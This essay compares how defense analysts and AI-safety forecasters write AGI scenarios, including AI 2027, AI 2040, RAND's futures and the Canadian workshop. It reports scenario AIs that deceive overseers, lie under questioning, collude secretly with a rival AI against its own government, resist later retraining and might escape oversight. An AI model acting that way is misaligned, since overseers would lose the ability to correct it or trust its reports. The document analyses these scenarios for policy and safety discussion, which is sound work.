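Officials also depend on companies to tell them what the models can do. CNAS (2025) warned in a report on preparing for AI risks that expertise remained concentrated in a handful of companies, that the government was "playing catch-up", and that existing agreements to share information were voluntary.

For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national-security figures. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues think sound policy will depend on better information from AI companies, just as Cold War thinking about deterrence depended on nuclear scientists. The comparison is a little generous to the companies, because the scientists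 who built the bomb worked for the government. An AI company has investors to impress and secrets to keep, so it may have reason to exaggerate one model's abilities and say nothing about another's.

Companies don't always do what their government wants. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk even while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In China, Segal thinks the Communist Party is clearly in command, although its interests and those of technology firms don't always overlap. Treating companies as extensions of the state is therefore a better approximation for China than for the United States.

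The dispute also drew attention to nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that whether either government takes total control of its labs will depend on how it perceives the risks and on leaps in AI development. An executive who feared a takeover would have a reason to delay reporting such a leap.

### Cold War 2 with a hidden model

In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China have roughly equal AGI. Suppose China's best model matches the best one American officials know about, but an American company is already using an unreleased model six months ahead of both. Officials learn about each new model six months after the company starts using it.

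Everyone has progressed at the same pace until now. The unreleased model then doubles the company's pace, which is close to the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic. The table shows progress in months at the ordinary pace, counting from the best model officials know about at the start.

| Time | Company's best model | Best model known to officials | China's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0 | 0 |
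| Six months later | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| One year later | 30 | 18 | 12 |

After six months, officials still think the US and China are exactly even, but the company is a year ahead of China. After a year, they think the US leads by six months, when the real lead is 18 months.

At first this changes little in RAND's story, because a model that only its developer uses doesn't help the navy. Both countries keep building drones and competing for influence. But several events could now change the story.

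One risk is theft. If Chinese spies copy the company's best model after six months, and China has enough chips to run it, it will have a model a year ahead of any the Pentagon knows about.

The hidden model could also undermine diplomacy. At the unofficial talks that Pavel and colleagues suggest, American experts might tell their Chinese counterparts that the two countries are level, believing it to be true. Then an employee resigns and reveals the model. If Beijing decides that Washington lied, it may suspect a plan to break the stalemate. Even if it decides that Washington didn't know, it has little reason to trust American promises about what American companies will do.

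The hidden model might also be misaligned. Only the company's own staff would be able to notice, and a scenario with two evenly matched states could turn into The AGI Coup without either government making a decision.

If the company told the president at the start, the government could order independent tests, repair vulnerable networks or warn Beijing. But it could also keep the secret and try to exploit the lead, which would move the story toward The New '90s, or toward Mushroom Cloud Computing if China found out and panicked.

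The example depends heavily on the hidden model doubling the pace of research. Without any speedup, the company's lead would stay at six months, and most of Cold War 2 could happen as RAND describes it.

### Security researchers who have looked inside

Some of the best counterexamples to the charge come from CNAS and RAND themselves. Three months before *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) observed that national-security experts had paid limited attention to AI companies' commercial strategies. When they considered commercial pressure, they mainly worried that competition to release models would lead companies to cut corners on safety.

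CNAS examines four markets: businesses, consumers, governments and the company's own internal uses. Business and government customers tend to be cautious, so they may demand safer products. Consumers often know too little to do so. Internal use has no outside customer, and CNAS warns that it may "hinder transparency and create misuse and misalignment risks" that governments would struggle to manage. It therefore wants companies to be required to report certain severe risks to the government, particularly those from internal use.

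In their RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues call for AI companies to monitor how much of their research AI is automating. They consider this the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability, and think outsiders' estimates from indirect evidence would be much less reliable. But a company that published its figures when others did not might help its competitors or attract regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies may need to agree on common measures, perhaps with the government's help.

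In the altered Cold War 2, CNAS's rule would probably reveal the hidden model if the model could carry out dangerous cyberattacks or had deceived its developers. The rule might miss a well-behaved model that was very good at AI research. RAND's monitoring would detect that model's effect on research, but officials would learn of it only if the company shared the results. IFP adds legal protection for whistleblowers, which could give a worried employee a better way to reach officials than resigning and posting on social media.

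RAND's exercises also give companies a role, though usually as outside partners. After Two Moonshots, in which a company claims to have AGI, Predd and colleagues reported that players wanted a framework for government dealings with AI developers. Smith and colleagues found that players in Robot Insurgency expected to need AI companies' help to analyze the rogue agents, since most of the talent is in the private sector. In RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario, players act as business and civil-society leaders. An exercise set inside an AI company, with a promising model, a worried safety team and an unreturned call from the White House, would test decisions that these exercises leave out.

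### Whether safety writers overrate companies

Former employment at an AI company can't fully explain why *AI 2027* focuses on OpenBrain. Kokotajlo came to the scenario from OpenAI, and people who have worked at such a company may think that what happens there decides the future. But his co-authors include Alexander, a blogger, and Lifland, who is known mainly as a forecaster.

Insiders can also forecast badly. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, and who was wrong about the date. Newport also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger's comment shows that some people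 who still work at AI companies are alarmed too. It is much weaker evidence that his estimate is right, because colleagues who read the same research and talk every day may share the same mistakes.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. This is sensible, but complete separation would exclude former employees, who know things that outsiders don't, such as how a training run gets approved. Sarma and colleagues themselves thank Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, for his feedback.

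AI company employees don't always put companies at the center of their scenarios, either. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 are about whether democracies or China's government will lead in AI, much like a security scenario. That framing suits Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chips for its Chinese competitors, and it draws attention away from how the company makes its own decisions.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that *AI 2027* may underestimate governments. In the scenario, the US government leaves OpenBrain largely in charge until very late, whereas the real US government punished a leading AI company before anyone had built a superhuman coder. But that dispute was about how the armed forces could use a finished model. It didn't give officials control over what the company trained next, which is the decision that matters most in *AI 2027*.

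How much attention security scenarios should give AI companies depends mostly on the speed of AI research. If a model can double the pace of its developer's research, a few managers may make important decisions before officials know those decisions are needed. Those managers will matter less if AI changes the world mainly as hospitals, factories and armies learn to use it, and leaving them out of security scenarios will then be a minor omission.

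## What counts as a good ending

In the second ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers and the officials overseeing them slow down in time and people survive, but *AI 2027* doesn't recommend this ending. Two of RAND's eight futures also favor the United States, and *AI 2040* ends with a superintelligence and the hope that people could trust it. Five questions help compare these four endings: who holds power, whether people can still correct AI systems, whether anyone could reverse the outcome, how other countries fare, and what had to go right.

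### Two futures in which America gains

In RAND's "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. Defensive military uses keep pace with offensive ones, so AGI doesn't upset the balance of forces. AGI is also widespread enough that people can use it to protect themselves against cyberattacks. American and European regulators agree on common rules that let companies deploy AGI quickly in both markets. The United States, Europe and other allies stop China and Russia from getting advanced chips, and both countries fall further behind.

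Pavel and colleagues compare this to the internet, which the United States developed and shared first with its allies. They think many policymakers and technologists hope for something similar with AGI. For that to happen, the United States must keep its lead in research and talent, and AGI must earn enough for private investors to keep funding it. Allies must also help restrict access to chips, since the United States doesn't control the supply chain alone, and developers must make AGI reliable. Even then, the United States might gain little, because a country that follows closely behind could get most of the benefits.

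The New '90s assumes that AGI favors attackers because it is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them. The US government therefore takes direct control of AI development and decides who else gets access, instead of letting the technology spread. Other countries build AGI more than a year after the US does and take years longer to put it to use. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which strengthens the economy and the armed forces.

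The right policy depends on whether AGI favors attack or defense, so an official can't simply choose the more attractive of these two futures. If AGI favors attack, sharing it widely arms criminals and hostile states. If defense keeps up with attack, hoarding AGI offends allies and leaves society less able to protect itself.

RAND's standard for both futures is a relative increase in American power, which barely covers who would hold power inside the United States. In The New '90s, Pavel and colleagues assume that the government finds ways to deploy AGI safely and that AGI doesn't undermine the state's legitimacy. They don't explain what would stop a president from using AGI against domestic opponents. A president who did so could still make the country stronger than its rivals, so that future would belong in the same column of RAND's table.

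### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

The slowdown ending begins when the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to reassess Agent-4. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. Several dozen outside researchers join the alignment team and question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies' lies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which is less capable and still misaligned but thinks in English that people can read. By studying those thoughts, researchers find a training method that produces an aligned successor, Safer-2.

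While OpenBrain retreats, DeepCent narrows the gap. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down five rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent still catches up in December 2027, but the extra computing power slowly puts OpenBrain ahead again. In February 2028 the president rejects a compromise with China in favor of a strategy called "We win, they lose". By April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4.

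The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, and it secretly offers to betray its government. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest, and they draw up a peace treaty to hide the deal. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. In 2030 the AIs help Chinese protesters overthrow the Communist Party without bloodshed, and elections follow. Other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but that America obviously controls. Poverty disappears, and people begin to settle the solar system.

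For much of this time, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the most powerful AI. It adopts some sensible safeguards: changing the AI's written rules requires the whole committee's approval, every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, and both parties get the same help in the 2028 election. The AI Futures Project doesn't think this arrangement can last. Eventually the committee has to give up its power to democratic institutions or use the AIs to end democracy, perhaps permanently. The scenario presents both as plausible and leaves the outcome open.

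People's ability to correct the AIs also declines. AIs write most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and the human researchers know that they would discover a mistake too late. As in the race ending, both countries then switch to Consensus-1, which must enforce the treaty despite any later orders or retraining, so people cannot correct it if the treaty turns out to be bad.

AI 2027 presents this ending as a best guess at how people might keep control after the committee's vote, and says it "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". It also needs luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". AI 2027 includes the ending partly because Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something similar, and to encourage those companies to describe their own idea of success.

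In the later *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project judges the endings of *AI 2027* more harshly, saying that the story predicted either extinction or "irreversible concentration of power". By that description the slowdown ending is also a failure, although the original story left some chance that the committee would give up control.

### Miracles and an American victory

MIRI's Max Harms says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't object to writing hopeful stories, but he wants readers to recognize this one as an exercise in hope.

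The first miracle is that Agent-4 waits for the committee's decision instead of escaping. Another is that national leaders take misalignment seriously. Harms expects people used to managing other people to ask for better oversight, when the task is to build a different kind of mind. He also thinks that a country that went back to an older model would be overtaken, and that if both countries paused, people who wanted to go faster would take models abroad and start again there. He finds the 2028 election suspiciously free of partisan conflict. He also worries that if OpenBrain selects hard for models that seem safe, it may get models that are good at hiding problems.

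The objection that Agent-4 might escape matters more than the one about a bitter election, because an escape would end the story before Safer-1 existed, while the election might change only who controls Safer-4. The warning in Qiushi about AI escaping human constraints is some evidence against Harms's view of Chinese leaders, though an essay in a party journal falls far short of a decision to stop.

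Another critic objects that in *AI 2027* only American AI is ever aligned. The safe outcome is therefore also the one in which America wins, and readers may conclude that beating China matters most. The critic points to Vice President JD Vance, who read the scenario and later told an interviewer that he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might carry on.

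One reader replied that it matters whether the first superintelligence is aligned, not who builds it. If every American AI company collapsed, DeepCent would probably automate its research and run into the same trouble as OpenBrain. Another reader was encouraged that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause outright, since people in Washington usually start from the need to beat China.

The plot also explains why the two countries' AIs differ. DeepCent has less computing power and fewer alignment experts, and its leaders think they can't slow down without losing. So they choose a quick fix and persuade themselves that it works. OpenBrain can retreat because the president gives it five times DeepCent's computing power.

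That answers the charge that the difference is arbitrary, but the critic is right about how the story is likely to affect readers. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending when they first wrote the scenario. They wrote the slowdown ending afterward, looking for the most likely way for people to stay in control. Suppose they had reversed the countries, so that China slowed down, aligned its AI and oversaw a bloodless change of government in Washington. The AI would be just as safe, but few American officials would call it a good ending. They would object to who rules, an issue American readers can easily overlook in the original ending.

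### The world of AI 2040

*AI 2040* tries to avoid a single winner. Astral Codex Ten calls it a wish list and a positive vision, but the AI Futures Project's announcement calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

Because companies publish their research and nobody races ahead, dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI in the late 2030s would be rather like food, in that regulators would make companies disclose the ingredients and customers could choose among many similar products. No company would have the only army of AIs, so none could easily use its AIs to manipulate elections. Most people would be far richer, and many would live in new homes built by robots. Kokotajlo expects political factions and ideologies to change enormously, partly in response to ideas from AIs.

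The plan is also meant to keep progress reversible, since the two countries would destroy each other's new data centers if the deal broke down. But destroying the data centers wouldn't bring back the old jobs and political parties, or erase what people had learned from the published research.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is based on the view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Kokotajlo isn't sure that a decade would be long enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the alignment research. He is more hopeful if researchers first produce trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability, because a billion of them thinking 100 times faster than people could do as much thinking in a year as 100 billion people, and might solve alignment in a few years.

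At the end of *AI 2040*, people would give up much of their control. One of the AI Futures Project's co-authors wrote, in reply to a comment, that by this stage "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The co-author also admitted that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult, and that the group should have thought about this more carefully. People also hand over control to AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but in *AI 2040* many companies and governments have spent a decade checking the AIs first.

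### Lasting leads and reversible outcomes

| | Multilateral Coalition | The New '90s | Slowdown ending | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power? | The United States and its allies | Washington, working with American companies | A small American committee, which may or may not give it up | Many companies and governments, then increasingly AIs |
| Can people correct AI? | RAND assumes so | RAND assumes so | At first, but much less after Safer-4 | Yes in the 2030s, unclear after the handoff |
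| Can anyone reverse the outcome? | Rivals might catch up | Rivals might, if they got enough chips | Probably not | Partly, until superintelligence |
| How do other countries fare? | Allies gain and rivals fall behind | They depend on American permission | They grow rich under American control | They share in the research and wealth |
| What had to go right? | Alignment, allied cooperation and a useful technical lead | Alignment, American self-reliance and effective controls | Alignment in a few months and restraint by the committee | Alignment by about 2040 and a deal that lasts |

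All four endings depend on alignment working, but they differ on whether the winner's position should last. An American defense planner would see it as a weakness of The New '90s that China could soon overcome the US lead. Someone worried about concentrated power might find this reassuring, because it would limit what Washington could do with its lead. If the lead became permanent and AGI became superintelligence, RAND's future would look a lot like the concentration of power that *AI 2040* is designed to prevent.

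### RAND's common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues propose a standard that draws on both groups' concerns. They argue that to realize the benefits of AI, humanity needs both a way for people and AI to coexist in which "humans retain meaningful agency" and a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough for people to build that way of living. The paper aims to turn a polarized debate into work on concrete strategies. Matt Chessen, one of its co-authors, also reviewed *AI 2027* before publication.

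Predd and colleagues call the two conditions interdependent. A government that expects an attack will be tempted to give its AIs more authority without checking them properly. And a treaty between governments means little if their AIs can make a secret deal, as Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 do.

Neither of RAND's favorable futures is clearly stable. In both, American policy keeps China behind, partly by denying it chips. Mushroom Cloud Computing begins in much the same way, with Chinese leaders who fear they will never catch up, but it ends on the edge of war. Pavel and colleagues assume that a weakened China accepts its position in the favorable futures and threatens Taiwan in Mushroom Cloud Computing. A planner who wanted China to accept its position would need to make falling behind tolerable for Beijing, for example by guaranteeing it a share of the benefits.

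The slowdown ending achieves peace, but two AIs arrange it, and one of them deceives its own government. Chinese citizens get elections without having much say in how their country changes. Americans may or may not recover control from the committee. Human agency is weak even though the AI is aligned, because in this story an AI counts as aligned if it obeys a few people.

*AI 2040* comes closest to meeting both conditions, at least during the 2030s. Rivals can inspect each other's work and punish cheating, and no single company or government controls the best AI. But *AI 2040* gives the deal about an even chance of serious trouble within ten years. How much agency people have is also debatable when only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. They can vote and have plenty of money, but they can no longer pressure a government by refusing to work.

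The handoff in 2040 is a harder case. People who freely choose to let trustworthy AIs run things have exercised agency, and they might keep it if they can later change their minds. If they can't undo the handoff, it would be their last important decision. *AI 2040* has a detailed plan for going back if the deal between governments fails, which includes destroying new data centers, but that would do little against a superintelligence that people had already put in charge.

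## Why defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters imagine AGI differently

Defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters describe different endings partly because they write scenarios for different reasons. Defense planners want responses that will work in many futures, including ones nobody expects, while forecasters want to predict the one that happens. Both groups have stated these aims, so this explanation is the best documented. Explanations based on the writers' training or favorite analogies involve more guesswork.

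### What each group wants from a scenario

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) begins with three American presidents whose foreign policy plans failed. Before the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush meant to reduce the country's commitments abroad. Barack Obama was trying to pull out of the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world drew him back in. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia so that he could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. Each time, officials could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly not planned for the worst outcomes.

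Chorev and Predd think nobody can know exactly how AI will develop. They want leaders to be ready to change their plans, whether those leaders are bullish or bearish on AI. Sullivan and Feldman write more bluntly, in the essay that Kritik Bakis republished, that "Washington does not need another prediction about the AI age."

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" instead of dates to plan around. They point out that a forecast alone is a poor guide to action, because an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that to 5 percent or 40. They also call the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 "of limited operational consequence". That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to prepare at all, but the difference matters a great deal to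 someone who needs two years to secure a data center.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters spend much of their time on differences of that size. In replies to blog readers, the project said its first priority is being correct, its second is explaining its ideas to a wide audience, and reaching particular powerful groups is "maybe third". One reader asked why people who expected AGI so soon weren't organizing a political campaign. Kokotajlo answered that his skill is predicting the future and that others would probably be better at advocacy.

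AI-safety forecasters also want to improve policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write out how they would succeed, a test the group later applied in *AI 2040*. Some turn out to be "applause lights", which sound good but commit nobody to anything. Suppose a think tank recommends working with allies to keep AGI safe. The recommendation is unfinished if someone writing the scenario can't decide which ally asks for what, or what the US government does when an American company refuses.

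The AI Futures Project is also wary of plans that work only if a government or company acts against its own incentives. One reader objected that leaders often act on ego or whim. The project replied that such a plan might still be sound, but that its supporters should explain why they expect the government or company to act that way.

Both groups are therefore testing policies. RAND would test a policy in different possible futures to see where it fails, while the AI Futures Project follows it through a single future step by step.

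### One detailed story or several short ones

A long story is unlikely to come true in every detail. If it has ten independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance of all ten happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Readers can easily miss this because extra detail makes a story more convincing.

Still, the 11 percent figure makes such a story sound less useful than it is. The chance that exactly one step is wrong is 27 percent, and the chance that exactly two are wrong is 30 percent, so the story has about a 68 percent chance of getting at least eight steps right. No other single sequence is as likely. But some steps matter much more than others. *AI 2027* could be right about almost everything up to October 2027 but wrong about the committee's 6–4 vote, which would make the race ending the wrong ending.

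People can grade a scenario that gives dates, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with *AI 2027*. Writing one also exposes gaps. A reader of the scenario-scrutiny post observed that anyone writing a concrete scenario has to settle who may make decisions, who can overrule them, and who will comply without being forced. RAND's account of The AGI Coup is so short that it leaves these questions open.

A set of futures avoids false precision and makes it harder for officials to become attached to one story, but it can also be impossible to refute. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertainties into five scenarios for testing policies. GO-Science says the real future will include elements of each. That is probably true, but it means almost no outcome could show the set to be wrong.

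It can also be hard to tell which future planners expect, because they often choose scenarios for their importance rather than their likelihood. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. It leaves out a world in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy. A reader who treated the scenarios as a representative sample would therefore overestimate the danger of open models.

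Officials often need to know which future is likely, because few policies are best in every future. Suppose strict export controls on chips are worth 10 if rivals struggle to copy American AI, but −2 if China can make good chips of its own. Spending the same effort on cyber defense is worth 5 either way. The controls are the better choice only if the chance that copying is hard exceeds 7/12, or about 58 percent. An official who chooses between them without estimating that chance is still making an unexamined assumption about whether it exceeds 58 percent.

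One remedy is to attach probabilities to the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* asks governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to name a base case and test their policies against more dangerous alternatives.

Both groups use single stories as well as sets of scenarios. Each of RAND's crisis exercises follows one invented story, because players need a particular crisis to respond to. The AI Futures Project has written a small set: two endings for *AI 2027*, a version with closer competition among American companies, and *AI 2040*. Within AI safety, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk), a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues for sets on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting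 methods produce reliable predictions. The choice of form seems to depend more on the task than on the writer's group.

### Training, audience and analogies

Differences in purpose help explain why AI-safety forecasters write long stories and defense analysts write sets of scenarios, but not why *AI 2027* centers on a misaligned AI and *Superpowers and AGI* centers on China.

Some critics blame the writers' training. A hardware engineer commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the forecasters must have backgrounds in software and so didn't understand how slowly physical things change. He wrote that robots improve one prototype at a time and that nobody can double the capacity of the chipmaker TSMC in a year. He may be right about the robots and the chips, but his explanation of the forecasters' mistake is a guess. *AI 2027* had a blogger among its authors, and RAND's initiative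 isn't made up only of strategists, since Mitre and Predd list technologists, economists and philosophers among its members. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training don't always make similar forecasts.

The intended audience is a better-documented influence, because writers usually say whom they are writing for. It probably explains why *AI 2027* has a plot and RAND's futures come with policy lessons. It may also affect how willing writers are to give dates, though this is a plausible conjecture. A wrong date could embarrass an institution that advises the government, while a bold one can bring a small independent project the attention it needs.

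Writing for officials doesn't necessarily lead to cautious assumptions, however. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Some of the officials think tanks write for therefore already held beliefs much like the forecasters'.

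Analogies might also shape how people imagine AGI. RAND's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* models limited cooperation with China on the nuclear guardrails between the United States and the Soviet Union. Sullivan and Feldman discuss a second Manhattan Project and compare a possible American lead in AI with the country's position in 1945. Someone who compares AI to a nuclear bomb will mostly ask who has it, because a bomb can't design a better bomb. Thinking of AI as software that improves itself also raises the question of what goals the next version will have.

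Both groups use both analogies, which is a problem for this explanation. *AI 2040* borrows "mutually assured compute destruction" from nuclear strategy, and Sullivan and Feldman include self-improvement in their definition of superintelligence. People may also pick an analogy because it supports what they already think.

Beliefs about how capable AI will become seem to matter more. Sarma and colleagues put *AI 2027* among the "scaling maximalists", who expect larger versions of current systems, together with AI-assisted research, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Anyone who expects this has good reason to write about AI companies and their models, while someone who expects AI to remain a powerful but limited tool has much less reason to imagine it taking over.

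The Centre for Future Generations treated alignment as less critical in scenarios where AI doesn't automate AI research, because AI would then be less capable. It also discarded as unrealistic any scenario with an arms race but no such automation. The second decision is debatable, since countries have raced to build weapons that couldn't improve themselves. Still, both decisions show how a belief about whether AI will automate AI research can determine whether a set of scenarios includes either a dangerous race or a dangerous AI.

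### Four mixed cases

Some scenarios combine features of both groups, so they are useful for testing these explanations. One is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after working on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligent AI.

| Work | Form | Dates | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | One argument about one future | AGI by 2027 | China reaching superintelligence first |
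| *AI National Security Scenarios* | Five scenarios | Set in 2030 | Misuse, war, tyranny and rogue superintelligence |
| *The future of AI* | Five scenarios with ten endings | Dated episodes from mid-2025 | Concentrated power, misuse and loss of control |
| *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Eight worlds | None | Losing the American lead, with loss of control in some worlds |

Aschenbrenner worked as a safety researcher and expected AGI about as early as Kokotajlo did, but he described the stakes as a hawkish defense analyst might. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, quotes him as saying that "the free world's very survival" depends on the outcome. So two people can agree about how capable AI will be and still disagree about the main threat. Someone who expects researchers to learn to control superintelligence in time will worry more about which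 country builds it first.

Kannegieter's reasons for doubting AGI by 2027 have held up poorly. One was that the best model scored only 43 percent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. By February 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, a Google model had scored about 85 percent on a harder version. Kannegieter also warned that officials who think they are in a short race for survival could justify almost anything, and compared this to the Cold War fears that led the United States into Vietnam. This objection has held up better, because a frightened government could act recklessly even if Aschenbrenner's date were right.

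The Canadian government's 2025 workshop offers a test of how audience influences scenarios, because security and intelligence officials took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 scenarios. They chose five, favoring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five feature superintelligence by 2030. They left out futures that stop at AGI because they expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately.

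Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore recommend, as an AI-safety paper might, that nobody develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They also worry that countries will adopt AI too slowly and lose ground to rivals, a standard concern of security analysts.

Writers can evidently take loss of control seriously even when their audience is security officials. But the workshop is weak evidence that officials reach this view on their own. Cass-Beggs runs an initiative on global AI risks, and participants received the scenarios in a background paper before they arrived. *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, a policy paper from the Network for Strategic Analysis, has since cited the workshop's conclusion that governments must prepare now. It adds that more than 30 members of parliament and senators have called superintelligence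 a national-security priority.

This set of scenarios is unusually frank about which outcomes to expect, although some of those expectations appear only in the footnotes. It calls the scenario in which AI stalls "highly unrealistic". It also expresses doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. Two of its scenarios assume such control, and they are included because some companies and policymakers hope for that outcome. The remaining scenarios are rogue superintelligence and a "precarious precipice", where AI is just short of AGI and could leap ahead at any time.

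The Centre for Future Generations drew on work from both groups, including a RAND study of emerging technology and *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future.

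These scenarios have dates, so readers can start comparing them with events. In "Plateau", companies run short of good training data and progress has slowed considerably by late 2026. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed counts heavily against that scenario. A planner can now give "Plateau" less weight and spend more time on the others. RAND's futures are undated, which makes this kind of adjustment much harder.

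Sullivan and Feldman come closest to isolating the effect of beliefs about capability, because they write all eight worlds for the same readers and change only the assumptions. In their first world, superintelligence is possible, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing. They think Washington might need emergency powers and a new Manhattan Project in that world. They also say avoiding a loss of human control would "move center stage", and they consider an agreement with China to limit development, though they expect it to be fragile.

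The fifth world differs only in that AI progress reaches a limit. The emergency then becomes a long competition to innovate, so they recommend steady investment in research, robotics and manufacturing. Changing one assumption about AI therefore brings a former national security adviser much closer to the proposals in *AI 2040*.

Sullivan and Feldman define success as greater American security, prosperity and democratic values, and none of their three questions is whether people can control AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota made control one of their three variables, so they have a separate scenario for rogue superintelligence.

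Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a scenario's purpose mostly explains its form, while its content depends more on whether the writer believes that superintelligence is coming soon and that people will be able to control it. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both expected superintelligence within a few years, but they feared different things. Many security writers leave both questions open, so a rival state is the obvious danger for them to write about.

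### People and methods in common

The two groups also influence each other directly. RAND's researchers cite *AI 2027*, which uses RAND's security levels for model weights. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for his feedback, along with Ajeya Cotra of METR and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, 18 months after RAND's Jim Mitre did.

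Other researchers connect the two groups. While writing its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations got informal feedback through its contacts with the *AI 2027* team. It also met regularly with other researchers in the AI Scenarios Network, a study group that Convergence Analysis founded. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include both *AI 2027* and a RAND paper among examples of AI scenarios.

These exchanges help each group notice what it has missed, but they also make agreement less informative. Suppose an official reads *AI 2027*, then a RAND report that cites it, then a European study whose authors consulted the *AI 2027* team. If all three warn that AI might soon automate AI research, the official may think three independent sources have confirmed the danger, even though they share some of their evidence and reasoning.

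Sarma and colleagues similarly worry that forecasters and AI companies could make the same errors because they share social networks and incentives. They want economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to join the work. These specialists might not forecast any better, but they would probably make different mistakes.
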